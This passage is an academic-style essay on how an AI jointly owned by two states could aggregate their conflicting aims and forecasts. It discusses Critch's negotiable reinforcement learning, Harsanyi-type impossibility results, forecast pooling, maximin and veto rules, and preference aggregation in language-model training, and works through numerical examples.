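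The only policy that meets all three is to allow every trade, so a regulator that wants to stop some bets has to give up at least one. Duffie points out that it is hard in practice to tell a bet from a hedge. For example, a river treaty that gives irrigation priority after a dry spring isn't necessarily a bet, since it may just send water to the fields when they need it most.

Finally, refusing such bets may prevent the states from reaching an agreement. Suppose that without a deal Alice and Bob would race for the cake and damage it, so the winner would get something worth 25 and the loser would get nothing. If each is 90 per cent sure of winning, each expects 22.5 from the race. Neither will accept an even split, worth 20 to each, but both will accept the colour bet, which each values at 27.

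The bet passes the no-betting test when the alternative is this race. If Alice and Bob both thought they had even chances of winning the race and of being right about the colour, each would expect 15 from the bet and 12.5 from the race. An even split would be better still by that forecast, but they are too confident of winning the race to accept it. The bet passes only because the race damages the cake. If the winner could take a whole cake worth 30, there would be no shared forecast under which both expected to gain from the bet. So someone who worries about spurious agreement can support a bet that prevents a destructive race, but still object to the same bet between owners who would otherwise have shared.

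### Critch's reservations

In the 2020 interview with Filan, Critch explained why he does not recommend his own theorem. He imagined agreeing to record the conversation with a service that, unknown to him, did not respect privacy. He would have agreed only by mistake and suffered for it later. An AI that followed the theorem would repeat that kind of bet for as long as it ran. When Filan asked how the research could do harm, Critch described people who adopt the formula because it looks great by their own beliefs and then get "really screwed over".

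He saw a trade-off between fairness and cooperation. Owners who can bet on their beliefs will agree to more deals, but the results are unfair to those who misunderstood what they were joining. He wanted to add fairness as a constraint but had no theorem that gave the right balance. He was reluctant to give up the extra cooperation because he feared that countries with separate systems might go to war over AI.

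Filan pointed out that the stock market also rewards people who know more, and that it seems to work. Critch replied that people had revolted against it, as in Occupy Wall Street, and that it gives a lot of resources to people and institutions that are good at prediction. Filan answered that an investor who knows very little can still buy an index fund and share in the market's growth. An owner state can do something roughly equivalent by adopting its partner's forecast, in which case its weight never changes. But the AI would then also use that forecast to judge what is good for the state, and a government may not want to leave that judgment to a rival.

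Critch hoped researchers would design ways for the institutions that govern powerful AI to share information. He told Filan that we should try not to disturb people's preferences, but that people can update each other's beliefs, a possibility completely missing from his paper. Sharing information would solve the problem in the recording example, where one party knows something the other does not. It would help less when two states have exchanged all their data and still disagree.

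## Fixed weights with one pooled forecast

Two states may share all their data and still disagree, and their AI has to act anyway. The main alternative to negotiable reinforcement learning is an AI that combines the owners' forecasts into one, uses that pooled forecast to judge what is good for everybody, and never changes the weights on their aims. It doesn't settle bets between its owners. With equal weights, it would split Alice and Bob's cake in half whatever its colour.

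This AI turns down a bet that both its owners want. In general, no choice of weights or pooling rule can prevent that.

### Why one belief and one utility function conflict with unanimity

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser published an impossibility theorem about such groups in 1979, and Mongin proved a version for the standard theory of subjective probability in 1995. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl 2020) states Mongin's result clearly. Suppose each member maximizes expected utility using its own probabilities, the group does the same with one set of probabilities and one utility function, and the group respects every unanimous preference. Then the group's preferences must be identical to those of a single member, a dictator, unless all members have the same beliefs or the same utility function.

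The shared dam shows why. An AI that respects every unanimous preference will rank policies by w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂], for much the same reason as in the geometric argument. If both weights are 0.5, and A puts the chance of a wet spring at 70 per cent while B puts it at 40 per cent, a unit of utility that A would receive only after a wet spring adds 0.35 to the sum, and the same unit for B adds 0.20. One unit for A then counts as much as 1.75 units for B. After a dry spring the figures are 0.15 and 0.30, so one unit for A counts as much as half a unit for B.

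A group with one belief and one utility function can't trade at two different rates. It multiplies A's and B's utilities by the same probability of a wet spring, so the exchange rate between them is the same in any weather. The two rates match only if A and B agree about the weather, or if one of them has zero weight and there is nothing to trade. The other exception is when A and B want exactly the same things. Then the exchange rate doesn't matter, and the sum is the expected value of their common utility under an average of their forecasts.

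The theorem doesn't apply to Critch's AI because the AI's exchange rate changes with the weather. We can't separate the probability it gives a wet spring from the weight it gives each state. We could say it gives a wet spring a 50 per cent chance and, if one comes, weights A and B at 0.7 and 0.4, or that it gives a wet spring a 55 per cent chance and weights them at 0.64 and 0.36. With matching adjustments for a dry spring, both descriptions lead to the same choices.

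Mongin and Pivato (2019), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, found the same pattern in a society that respects every unanimous preference. Their society has probabilities only for matters on which its members' probabilities agree, and the weights on its members can depend on how a disputed matter turns out. They regard this flexibility as an advantage that partly offsets the problem of spurious unanimity. They also proved that if society has a single belief and fixed weights, adding the full Pareto principle requires every member to have the same probabilities as society.

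### Respecting agreement where the odds are shared

The pooled design keeps the single belief and the fixed weights, and gives up part of the Pareto principle. Gilboa and colleagues worked out in 2004 how much of the principle it can keep. They call an option a lottery if all the members agree on the probability of each of its possible outcomes. Their restricted Pareto condition applies only to lotteries: if every member is indifferent between two of them, the group must be indifferent too. As long as events can be divided finely enough, a group meets this condition if and only if

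U₀ = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … and P₀ = v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …,

where U₀ and P₀ are the group's utility and forecast and the v's add up to one. The a's and the v's are separate. A state could have 30 per cent of the weight on aims and 70 per cent of the share in the forecast.

The formula for utility follows from Harsanyi's theorem, which applies when members agree on the probabilities. The formula for the forecast is more surprising, since the condition doesn't involve disputed probabilities. Suppose A and B both give an event an even chance, but the group gives it 60 per cent, and the group prefers outcome X to outcome Y. One policy produces X if the event happens and Y if it doesn't, and another does the reverse. Each state sees an even chance of X under either policy, so it is indifferent between them, whatever it thinks of X and Y. The group would prefer the policy that produces X if the event happens,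 which breaks the condition. So the group must also give the event an even chance.

Suppose A gives two events, E and F, a 70 per cent chance each, and B gives each of them 40 per cent, but the group thinks E more likely than F. If events divide finely, there is another event to which A, B and the group each give half their probability of E plus half their probability that F does not happen. A gives it 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.5 and B gives it 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, but the group gives it more than 0.5, which we have just ruled out. The group's probability for an event can therefore depend only on the members' probabilities for it. A similar argument with mixtures of events shows that the relation is linear. Some of the v's could still be negative, unless we add further conditions like those that give positive weights in Harsanyi's theorem.

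Governments may rarely agree exactly on probabilities. In 2021, Antoine Billot and Xiangyu Qu derived the same kind of average from a condition that also applies when members disagree. As *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* explains, they imagine the members exchanging beliefs, and the group must respect a unanimous preference if each member would still have it under every other member's forecast. The venture capital deal between Agnes and Barry passes this test, but the cake bet fails it.

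The decision theorist Howard Raiffa also favoured averaging. In 1968 he considered someone consulting several experts about both values and probabilities. He saw that every expert might prefer one option while their average utilities and average probabilities favoured another, and he thought the averages were the better guide. Gilboa and his co-authors add a political reason for wanting a positive result, which is that a ruling party might feel excused from trying to represent all the members of a society if nobody could do so. The 2004 theorem likewise shows that a joint AI need not serve only one of the states that own it, which those states could otherwise conclude from the impossibility theorem.

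### What evidence changes, and what it leaves alone

Suppose the AI averages the forecasts once, before it starts, and then updates the average by Bayes' rule. After a series of observations, owner 1's share in the pooled forecast is proportional to

v₁ × P₁(observations given actions),

and owner 2's share to the same expression with its own v and P. This is the factor by which negotiable reinforcement learning multiplies an owner's weight. With an averaged forecast, it changes only how much the AI believes each owner. The AI goes on maximizing the expected value of a₁U₁ + a₂U₂, with a₁ and a₂ as the states agreed them.

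The table shows the difference at the dam after one wet spring, if all the shares and weights start at 0.5.

| | Negotiable reinforcement learning | Averaged forecast, fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| A's share in a common forecast | no common forecast | 0.64 |
| Weight on A's aims | 0.64 | 0.5 |
| Forecast for judging what is good for B | B's own | the average |

In the earlier example, A correctly gives an event a 60 per cent chance and B gives it 50 per cent. After some 230 observations, A's beliefs carry about 99 per cent of the weight in the pooled forecast. Suppose the AI then had to choose between serving A fully (10, 0), serving B fully (0, 10) and a compromise (7, 7). An AI using negotiable reinforcement learning would serve A, while the AI with fixed weights would still compromise.

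With fixed weights and a pooled forecast, Critch's hidden coin decides only whose forecast is true. The correct utility function is the same weighted sum however the coin lands, so a wet spring is evidence about the river but not about whose aims are right.

The pooled design can also serve the worse forecaster better. Suppose A's model has earned 99 per cent of the weight in the pooled forecast, and the AI is considering a release of water that makes no difference to A. B's model predicts that the release would be worth 10 to B, while A's model predicts that it would flood B's fields, a loss of 5 for B. An AI using negotiable reinforcement learning opens the gates, because it judges B's interests by B's model. The pooled AI expects 0.99 × (−5) + 0.01 × 10 = −4.85 for B and keeps them shut. If A's model is right, negotiable reinforcement learning leaves B with little influence over the AI's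 decisions and also floods B's fields.

The better forecaster, A, loses little accuracy by pooling. An equal average gives any series of observations at least half the probability that A gave it, however long the series is. The average can't keep making much worse predictions than A, because A's forecast would gain weight in the average until their predictions were similar.

The two designs can disagree only when the owners differ in both their aims and their forecasts. If the owners have the same forecasts, both designs reduce to Harsanyi's formula. If they have the same aims, negotiable reinforcement learning already acts on an average of their forecasts, weighted by the owners' weights.

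### Choosing how to pool

The agreement would have to specify when the AI averages as well as how. Suppose A thinks a wet spring would bring a 20 per cent chance of a flood, and B thinks it would bring a 60 per cent chance. If the spring is wet, an AI that updates its original average gets about 35 per cent, because A predicted the wet spring better and now has the larger share of the average. An AI that lets each state update and then averages the results gets 40 per cent. Updating an average doesn't usually give the average of the updates, which Pivato and Tchouante (2024) count against arithmetic averaging in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*. If the AI took a fresh average with equal shares after every observation, A would never gain a larger share, however well it predicted.

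Geometric pooling removes the difference. For each possible course of events, the AI raises each owner's probability to the power of that owner's share and multiplies the results. It then rescales the products so that they add up to one. In the flood example, this gives about 38 per cent whether the AI pools before or after the wet spring. Pivato and Tchouante report that in 2021 Franz Dietrich proved a theorem like that of Gilboa and his co-authors, but with geometric instead of arithmetic averages, which makes the group's beliefs compatible with Bayesian updating.

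The drawback of this consistency is that an owner gains no weight by predicting accurately. If A is certain that an event happens 60 per cent of the time and B is certain that it happens 50 per cent of the time, an equal geometric pool predicts about 55 per cent forever. An arithmetic average moves towards A's figure if A is right. A geometric pool can still improve if the owners update their forecasts, because it combines them, but it cannot identify which of two owners who never update is right. The accurate owner's share therefore grows only if the forecasts are averaged arithmetically, and only once.

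Geometric pooling also gives more influence to confident owners. If A gives an event a 99 per cent chance and B gives it 50 per cent, the equally weighted arithmetic average is 74.5 per cent and the geometric one is about 91 per cent. An owner that gives an event zero probability makes the group's probability zero too. Under arithmetic averaging, the same owner would only reduce the group's probability, and would lose its share in the forecast if the event happened.

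Billot and Qu (2022), in *Deliberative Democracy and Utilitarianism*, suggest that deliberation could settle each member's share in the pooled forecast. Each member repeatedly replaces its forecast with an average of everybody's, weighted by how much it trusts each of them. In one of their examples, one person trusts herself and the other equally, while the other puts three quarters of his trust in himself. Repeated averaging brings them to a common forecast in which her original view has a share of one third and his has two thirds, because he defers to her less than she does to him. If she started at 25 per cent and he started at 75, they would end at 58.3 per cent with arithmetic averaging and 59.1 with geometric. Governments that understood the process would have a reason to understate how much they trusted each other, since doing so would increase their own shares.

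Brandl addresses a different gap, which is that the theorem of Gilboa and his co-authors lets the weights vary with the members' preferences. The theorem hardly restricts the group when there are at least as many members as possible outcomes, because almost any group utility is then a weighted sum of theirs. Brandl's central condition applies when a member who was indifferent to everything forms a preference. If the rest of the group was indifferent between two options, and the member's new forecast agrees with the group's about the chances of each outcome, the group must adopt the member's preference between them. With some further conditions, each member then has one weight for its forecast and another for its utility, and both stay the same when anyone's beliefs or aims change.

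This would suit a treaty that had to survive changes of government. If the members must also count equally, the group's forecast is the plain average of their forecasts. But the proof requires at least three members and four outcomes, so it applies to a river shared by three states but not to one shared by two. Brandl leaves open whether the result holds for two members.

### When each state knows something the other does not

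Averaging forecasts can go badly wrong if they reflect different private information. Mongin and Pivato give an example with a card drawn from a deck that contains one joker. Alice and Bob start with the same beliefs: a 49 per cent chance of a red card, 49 per cent of a black card, and 2 per cent of the joker. Alice privately learns that the card is not black, and Bob privately learns that it is not red. Each now gives the joker about a 4 per cent chance, and so does any average of their forecasts, but if they had shared what they learned, they would have known that the card was the joker.

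Mongin and Pivato call this complementary ignorance. It also undermines the restricted Pareto condition, because Alice and Bob agree on the probability of the joker and would both rather bet against the joker. Two intelligence services could easily be in this position if each had secretly ruled out a different suspect for an attack. Negotiable reinforcement learning would also give Alice and Bob the losing bet they both want.

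A third party with private information doesn't necessarily help. In an example from Pivato and Tchouante, two individuals and a planner each give an event a three-in-four chance, although any two of them could rule it out by combining what they know.

Geometric pooling happens to solve the card problem, because Alice rules out black and Bob rules out red, leaving only the joker. It works much less well if the evidence is strong but not conclusive. Suppose Alice gives black a 1 per cent chance, Bob gives red a 1 per cent chance, and both give the joker 4 per cent. The joker's probability in the geometric pool is then about 17 per cent. If Alice's and Bob's evidence is independent, combining it properly would give about 67 per cent.

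Pivato and Tchouante point out that a planner who knows the members' beliefs well enough to apply the restricted condition already knows enough to pool their private information. A joint AI with both complete forecasts could notice that Alice had ruled out black and Bob had ruled out red. It would then be reasoning about why its owners hold their beliefs, which it could not do with any averaging formula.

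Mongin and Pivato doubt that starting beliefs can be firmly separated from information learned later, because what counts as a starting belief depends on what one treats as background knowledge. A government's prior on the day the AI starts already reflects decades of intelligence work. This weakens the possible reply that the AI should average only the forecasts the owners held before they learned any secrets.

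Pivato and Tchouante conclude that choosing the weights on people's aims is an ethical problem and forming a common belief is a problem about evidence, so one theorem need not solve both. They apply unanimity only to choices that depend on something like a roulette wheel, or a late digit in the decimal expansion of an unknown number. People with very different beliefs give nearly the same probabilities to such events, whatever they have learned in private. Unanimity on these choices is enough to make the group's utility a weighted sum of its members' utilities, but it places no restriction on the group's forecast.

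The states could therefore fix the weights by treaty and take the forecast from a scientific body, or from the AI's own model if it predicted better than either government. A government that distrusted this outside forecast would no longer be assured that evidence could move the AI toward its view. The states could restore that assurance by averaging the outside forecast with those of the two governments, so that the AI would come to rely on whichever forecast best fit the observations.

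### What the owners give up

By their own forecasts, Alice and Bob each expect 20 from the pooled robot and 27 from the bet, so each gives up 7. The impossibility theorem implies that any AI with one forecast and fixed weights must cause some loss of this kind, unless it serves only one owner. Without the bet, the deal may also fail if an owner expects more than 20 elsewhere.

The loss has two parts, and an owner should expect one of them to be temporary. At the start, A has to accept an AI that puts the chance of a wet spring at 55 per cent when A thinks it is 70. But A expects the observations to support its own forecast, so it expects the AI's forecast to move towards its own. B expects the same for its forecast. The other part is permanent, because with fixed weights neither owner can gain the influence over the AI's aims that it expected to win from the other.

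Pooling also gives each state a new reason to misreport its forecast. Suppose keeping the reservoir full is worth 10 to A in any weather, and −20 to B if the spring is wet but 0 otherwise, while emptying it is worth 0 to both. With equal weights, the AI keeps the reservoir full only if it puts the chance of a wet spring below 50 per cent. If A and B honestly report 70 and 40 per cent, the average is 55 per cent and the AI empties it. If A reports 50 per cent instead, the average falls to 45 per cent and the AI keeps the reservoir full, so A gains 10 and B is exposed to the risk of a wet spring.

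Under negotiable reinforcement learning, A couldn't make the flood look less likely in this way, because the AI would judge B's losses by B's forecast. With fixed weights, if the spring turns out wet, A loses only part of its share in later forecasts and keeps its weight on aims. Fixed weights therefore protect a dishonest state as well as one that is honestly mistaken.

### States that are unsure of their own forecasts

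A government unwilling to name a single probability might say only that the chance of a wet spring is between 40 and 70 per cent. It might then prefer one policy to another only if the first does at least as well at every probability in that range. Eric Danan and colleagues found in 2016 that vaguer forecasts conflict less, up to a point. As *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* restates their theorem, a group can respect every unanimous preference and still give weight to everyone's aims if at least one forecast lies within all the members' ranges. The group's own range must then lie inside that overlap. These results assume that each member cares about some choice that leaves the others indifferent.

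The escape is narrower if members find some forecasts in their range more plausible than others. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that the group must then ignore somebody's aims unless there is a forecast that all members consider most plausible. Suppose A and B both allow anything from 40 to 80 per cent, but A's single best guess is 60 and B's is 59. One of them must have zero weight, even though their ranges are identical. Nakamura also shows that a condition weaker than the full Pareto principle has the same consequence. It requires the group to follow one member's preference whenever every other member finds the preferred option at least as good in every possible situation. The pooled AI breaks this condition too, because in the earlier example it kept the gates shut although B wanted the release and A was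 indifferent.

*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, by Leo Kurata and Kensei Nakamura, also considers what a group should do when its members can't decide between options. It proposes that if no member finds one option at least as good as another, the group shouldn't either. This rule gives one member complete control over the group's aims, even when all the members have the same range of forecasts.

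Their example has two politicians, Ann and Bob, and a reform that gives Ann 30 in one situation and −70 in another, with Bob's results reversed. The status quo gives both 0. Both think the chance of the first situation is somewhere between 20 and 80 per cent. Ann expects 10 from the reform if the chance is 80 per cent, and Bob expects 10 if it is 20 per cent, so neither finds the status quo at least as good as the reform at every probability in that range. Under the principle, the group therefore cannot find the status quo at least as good either. But the average of their utilities from the reform is −20 in either situation, so a group that weights them equally must prefer the status quo.

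Kurata and Nakamura avoid the problem by applying the principle only to options whose outcomes everyone ranks in the same way. The group's utility is then a weighted sum again. Whichever forecast we pick from each member's range, the group's range must contain some average of those forecasts. For example, if Ann's range is 60 to 80 per cent and Bob's is 20 to 30, the group can use 45 per cent as its only forecast, but not 80 per cent.

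Partial agreement makes a single forecast harder to reach. If Ann's range is 40 to 80 per cent and Bob's is 20 to 60, they share every forecast from 40 to 60. If both pick the same forecast, their average is that forecast, so the group has to keep every forecast they share. A joint AI for two such states couldn't act on one pooled number without breaking the principle. It would need a further rule for choosing when its forecasts favour different options, such as taking the option with the best worst case.

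Uncertainty about aims is easier to handle. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) considers members who agree on all the probabilities but are each undecided between several utility functions. The principle that led to a dictator over aims in the politicians' case now requires only that, for every selection of one utility function from each member, the group has a utility function that is a weighted sum of those selected. Governments that share a forecast could therefore remain undecided about what they want without having to let one of them dictate the AI's aims.

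## Objections to serving nations through a weighted sum

An owner's weight can change over time under negotiable reinforcement learning but not under the pooled design. In both, the AI always takes the action with the highest weighted sum at that moment. Some critics object to adding up the owners' utilities at all. The sum doesn't reflect how the AI arrives at an outcome, and a large enough gain for one state can outweigh any loss to another. Each state must also put everything it cares about on a single scale.

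### Tossing a coin for a prize that cannot be shared

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond described a government with one indivisible good and two people who have equal claims to it. The government can give the good to A, or toss a coin between A and B. If it cares equally about both people, Harsanyi's conditions require it to be indifferent between these policies, although many people think the toss is fairer. A joint AI with equal weights is also indifferent between serving state A fully and tossing a fair coin to decide which state controls it, since both score 5. Diamond traced the problem to the condition that a choice between two lotteries should depend only on where they differ. He thought this was reasonable for one person but not for a group.

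As Epstein and Segal (1992) recount in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, Harsanyi replied in 1975 that accidents of birth and life already distribute good and bad fortune at random. He asked why a "bureaucratic lottery" should be any fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". If coin tosses were valuable in themselves, a government would have a reason to reshuffle people's genes at random, and hardly anyone thinks it does. The argument for a toss also seems to require endless tosses, because once A has won, the government can again either give the good to A or toss a coin.

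Epstein and Segal answer that B no longer has an equal claim after the first toss, because B had an equal chance and lost. But the group must then remember the toss when it makes later choices. In their example, two people compete for one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to either, and can share two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person and two units are worth 3. The group wants to maximize the product of their expected utilities, so it plans to toss for the health and give each person one unit of money. Each person's expected utility is then 7, and the product is 49.

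Suppose person 1 wins the health. Sharing the money then gives a product of 12 × 2 = 24, while letting the loser have it all gives 10 × 3 = 30. If the group decides afresh at this point, it abandons its plan to share the money. To keep to the plan, it must maximize u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂ from then on. The extra terms favour the winner because the loser had the better prospects in the case that didn't occur.

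Epstein and Segal's theorem keeps Strong Pareto but replaces the condition Diamond rejected with two others. When the group finds two options equally good but its members disagree about them, the group must strictly prefer a fair toss between them. It must also be indifferent between tossing for those options at odds of one to two and at odds of two to one. The group's welfare is then a quadratic function of its members' expected utilities. For two owners, one such function is the product of their expected utilities, which is 5 × 5 = 25 for the toss and 0 for serving A outright.

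Diamond's example is a serious problem for someone who wants to know what makes an outcome fair. It matters less to governments negotiating over an AI, since they can agree to use the toss whenever the sum leaves a tie. They may also value a fair procedure themselves, in which case the toss will score higher. If each state rated losing after a fair toss at 1 instead of 0, the toss would score 5.5 and serving A outright only 5. They might also want the toss for practical reasons. Epstein and Segal cite an American judge who considered the 1841 eviction of passengers from an overloaded longboat. He held that the crew should have drawn lots, partly to guard against "partiality and oppression". A toss would likewise stop the state whose engineers built the AI from settling every tie in its own favour.

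### Serving the worst-off state first

An AI could instead choose the policy that gives the worst-off owner as much as possible, and break ties in favour of the next worst-off. The philosopher John Rawls made this "maximin" rule famous. The states have no weights to negotiate under this rule. If the AI can serve A fully, serve B fully or carry out a compromise worth 7 to each, it chooses the compromise.

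Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, objected that the maximin rule would force us to discriminate against the legitimate needs of anyone who is well off, healthy or talented. With two states, A and B, it ranks utilities of (3, 3) above (100, 2.9), so A gives up 97 for B to gain 0.1.

The worst-off rule also depends on where each state's scale begins. A weighted sum needs only an exchange rate between the states' units, but the AI must compare levels to find out who is worst off. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several rules for a power grid that cannot accept all the solar power its users generate. Suppose state A can generate 10 units and state B can generate 4, but their shared grid can take only 7. If we measure what each state loses, the worst-off rule cuts both by 3.5 units, leaving A with 6.5 and B with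 0.5. If we measure what each state delivers, the same rule gives each of them 3.5. An AI that minimized the total cut would be indifferent between the two divisions.

Hall and colleagues also distinguish fairness before the outcome of a chance event is known from fairness afterwards. Suppose the only compromise gives each of two states a utility of 4, while a fair coin toss for control gives each an expected utility of 5. If the AI applies the worst-off rule to expected utilities, it chooses the toss. If it applies the rule to results, it chooses the compromise, because the toss is certain to leave one state with nothing, even though both states would have preferred the toss beforehand.

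Minimizing inequality itself would be worse. Hall and colleagues show that minimizing the Gini index, a common measure of inequality, favors costs of 3 and 3 over costs of 1 and 2, although everyone is better off with the second pair. The worst-off rule avoids this because it never rejects an improvement for everyone.

### Guaranteed minimums and vetoes

States could keep the sum but limit what the AI may do to increase it. A river treaty might guarantee each state enough drinking water, or forbid the AI to act on a state's territory without that state's consent. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that can produce copyrighted stories. Most users might enjoy the stories, but the copyright holders could have a veto. One justification is that respecting the copyright holders requires taking their claim seriously.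 Another is that everybody would prefer such a veto after thinking through its benefits and drawbacks.

For states, a guarantee of this kind would limit the damage from a badly chosen weight or an exaggerated report. If A overstated all its utilities tenfold, the AI would favour A in most decisions, but it would still have to deliver B's drinking water. The guaranteed minimum may also help keep a losing state in the agreement.

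When the options include the compromise worth 7 to each state, an AI that gives A a weight of 0.8 serves A fully. If the treaty also guarantees each state an expected 3.5, the AI tosses a fair coin between serving A fully and the compromise, which gives A an expected 8.5 and B an expected 3.5. This policy also maximizes a weighted sum, with weights of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, though other policies tie with it. The guarantee therefore raises B's weight from 0.2 to 0.3, just enough to meet the minimum.

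The AI's options sometimes make the guarantee impossible to keep. If it can only serve A, with payoffs of (10, 0), or serve B, with payoffs of (0, 4), no lottery between the two gives both states 3.5, so the treaty needs a rule for that case. A guarantee about results can also be impossible to keep. If the treaty said that B's capital must never flood, the AI might be unable to release water or to hold it back, since either could carry a slight risk of flooding. States would do better to set a maximum probability of flooding and specify whose forecast the AI should use.

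A veto over each act can also block trades that both states want. Suppose one project would raise A's utility by 10 and lower B's by 1, and a second would raise B's by 10 and lower A's by 1. If each state vetoes the project that harms it, neither gains anything, though the two projects together would raise each state's utility by 9. They could avoid this by limiting vetoes to whole packages of decisions, or to a few matters that neither would trade away.

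### Agreeing on rules of conduct

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and reject merged preferences as the AI's goal. They doubt that a utility function can represent even one person's values, because some options may be impossible to compare. Comparing benefits between people then requires a moral justification that utility theory doesn't provide. They also argue that no computer could work out and satisfy everyone's preferences with a reasonable amount of computation. They add that no developer able to build such an impartial AI has an incentive to do so, and that building one would concentrate immense power in a single system.

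Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have many AI systems, each following norms that the people it affects have negotiated for its role. An AI that ran the shared dam might have to maintain a minimum flow, warn the downstream state before a large release, and give both governments the same gauge readings. Neither state would need to reveal how much electricity it would give up for irrigation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on such norms far more easily than on a scale that ranks every possible outcome. Inspectors could probably detect a missed warning more easily than a slightly wrong weight.

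But rules of this kind usually permit many actions, and the AI still has to choose one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that it could follow norms the parties would agree to if they negotiated. To predict that agreement, however, the AI would need to know what each state wants and what it expects from each proposal. The norms were supposed to make much of this information unnecessary.

Giving an AI principles to follow instead of outcomes to weigh doesn't remove the need to combine conflicting views. Some developers train a model to follow a written "constitution". *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), points out that somebody must first combine people's views about which principles to include, and then use discretion when the principles conflict.

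Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that if the parties cannot agree, and an AI's actions hardly affect outsiders, each party can run its own system and lose only the gains from cooperation. They accept that disagreement is more dangerous when the systems can seriously harm others, though they hope the parties would at least negotiate minimal safety standards. Critch's two nations are in this more dangerous situation.

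Norms therefore seem better suited to an AI with a narrow job, such as running a dam, than to one that will constantly face new kinds of decision. Two states could also combine the methods by having the AI choose, from the actions the norms permit, the one that maximizes a weighted sum.

### How language models combine judgements now

When developers train language models, they already combine the views of people who disagree, but rarely by adding utilities. In the standard method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Halpern and colleagues explain that, in an idealized version with unlimited data, this ranks answers as the Borda count does, by how often people prefer each one to a randomly chosen alternative. The method doesn't record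 how strongly people prefer an answer.

Training one scoring model on everyone's comparisons can also fail the most basic test of a joint AI, which is to respect unanimous preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, when the scores must be a simple function of an answer's features, training can rank one answer above another even if every person prefers the second. Later work extended this result to more flexible scoring models. The failure happens because one set of parameters has to fit all the comparisons at once, so training can override a unanimous preference if doing so improves the fit to other comparisons.

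A more egalitarian rule would require better data. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal, but the product of the utilities is higher for the first answer. One comparison from each person isn't enough to distinguish a population that hardly cares from one that is bitterly divided, but two are enough under certain conditions. Researchers have also tried training separate scoring models for different groups, then offering several answers or drafting a statement that all the groups can accept. These methods suit a chatbot better than a dam, where all the governments must share one water level.

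### Whether the weights guide the choice

A defender of weighted sums can reply that any efficient alternative is also a weighted sum. The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* warns that any other way of combining people's preferences could lead an AI to a choice that is bad for everyone. *"Near" Weighted Utilitarian Characterizations of Pareto Optima* (2020) proves that a result is Pareto-optimal if and only if it survives a series of weighted-sum maximizations, each with its own weights. Early rounds may give some owners zero weight, but the last must give everyone a positive weight. In the earlier choice between (10, 0) and (10, 3), giving B no weight left a tie. A second round that gives both states positive weight selects (10, 3).

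The reply is correct, but it only shows that each efficient result has suitable weights, and those weights can change with the options available. When the options are (10, 0), (7, 7) and (0, 10), an AI following the worst-off rule picks the compromise, which maximizes the weighted sum only if A's weight is between 0.3 and 0.7. If the AI can only serve A, yielding (10, 0), or serve B, yielding (0, 4), and lotteries are allowed, the worst-off rule has it serve A with probability 2/7 and B with probability 5/7, so that each state expects 20/7. An AI maximizing the sum would always serve A if A's weight were above 2/7, and always serve B if it were below. The lottery therefore requires a weight of exactly 2/7, or about 0.286, which is too low to produce the compromise in the first case.

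No single weight fits both choices. With a weight of 2/7 for A, serving B fully on the first menu scores 50/7, or about 7.14, which is more than the compromise's 7. On the second menu, the same weight does not single out the fair lottery, because every lottery scores the same, including serving A for certain. We could calculate the weight only after finding out what the worst-off rule would choose, so in this case the weights describe that choice but cannot guide it.

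*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024) draws a similar distinction for a planner who may choose at random. To respect unanimous preferences within each decision, the planner needs only some weights that fit that decision, and these can differ from one decision to the next. Harsanyi's theorem gives the same weights for every decision.

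### What it costs to change the weights

Changing the weights between decisions can leave both states worse off, as the repeated menu showed earlier. The worst-off rule can also do this when the AI applies it to each choice separately. Suppose the AI first chooses between 10 for A and 1 for B, and then between 1 for A and 10 for B. Under the worst-off rule, it uses lotteries that give each state an expected 10/11 per choice, or about 1.8 over both. With equal, fixed weights, it serves A the first time and B the second, and each state gets 10.

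The worst-off rule causes this loss only if the AI applies it to one decision at a time. Suppose the AI will face both of the earlier menus, and each state's utilities add up across them. If the AI applies the rule to each menu separately, each state gets 7 + 20/7, or about 9.86. If it applies the rule to the whole policy, it serves B fully on the first menu and A fully on the second, so each state gets 10. A fixed weight of 0.29 for A produces the same two choices, but the states needed a fairness rule and a list of the decisions ahead to find that weight.

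Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, studied how much it matters whether a group chooses before or after it learns which decision it faces. If timing must never matter and the results must be Pareto-optimal, the group has to maximize a weighted sum. A weaker condition is that nobody should expect to lose when the group chooses early. If removing options the group would not have chosen must also leave its choice unchanged, the group can use either a weighted sum or an egalitarian rule. If the two menus are equally likely, for example, each state expects about 4.93 if the AI waits and 5 if it plans ahead.

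Weights that change can also make a planner's comparisons inconsistent. Some economists judge tax policies with weights that depend on each person's circumstances, such as whether they deserve their income. *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies* (2021) proves, under its assumptions, that no consistent ranking of policies fits such weights unless they have a broadly utilitarian structure. The worst-off rule avoids this problem when the AI applies it to whole policies, because it ranks them by a single number, the utility of the worst-off owner.

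Planning ahead works only if the AI remembers what each state has already given up. In the plan that gives both states 10, A gets nothing from the first menu in return for everything from the second. If the AI forgot the first decision and applied the worst-off rule to the second menu alone, A would end with an expected 2.86 and B with 12.86. Epstein and Segal's group would make the same mistake if it forgot its coin toss.

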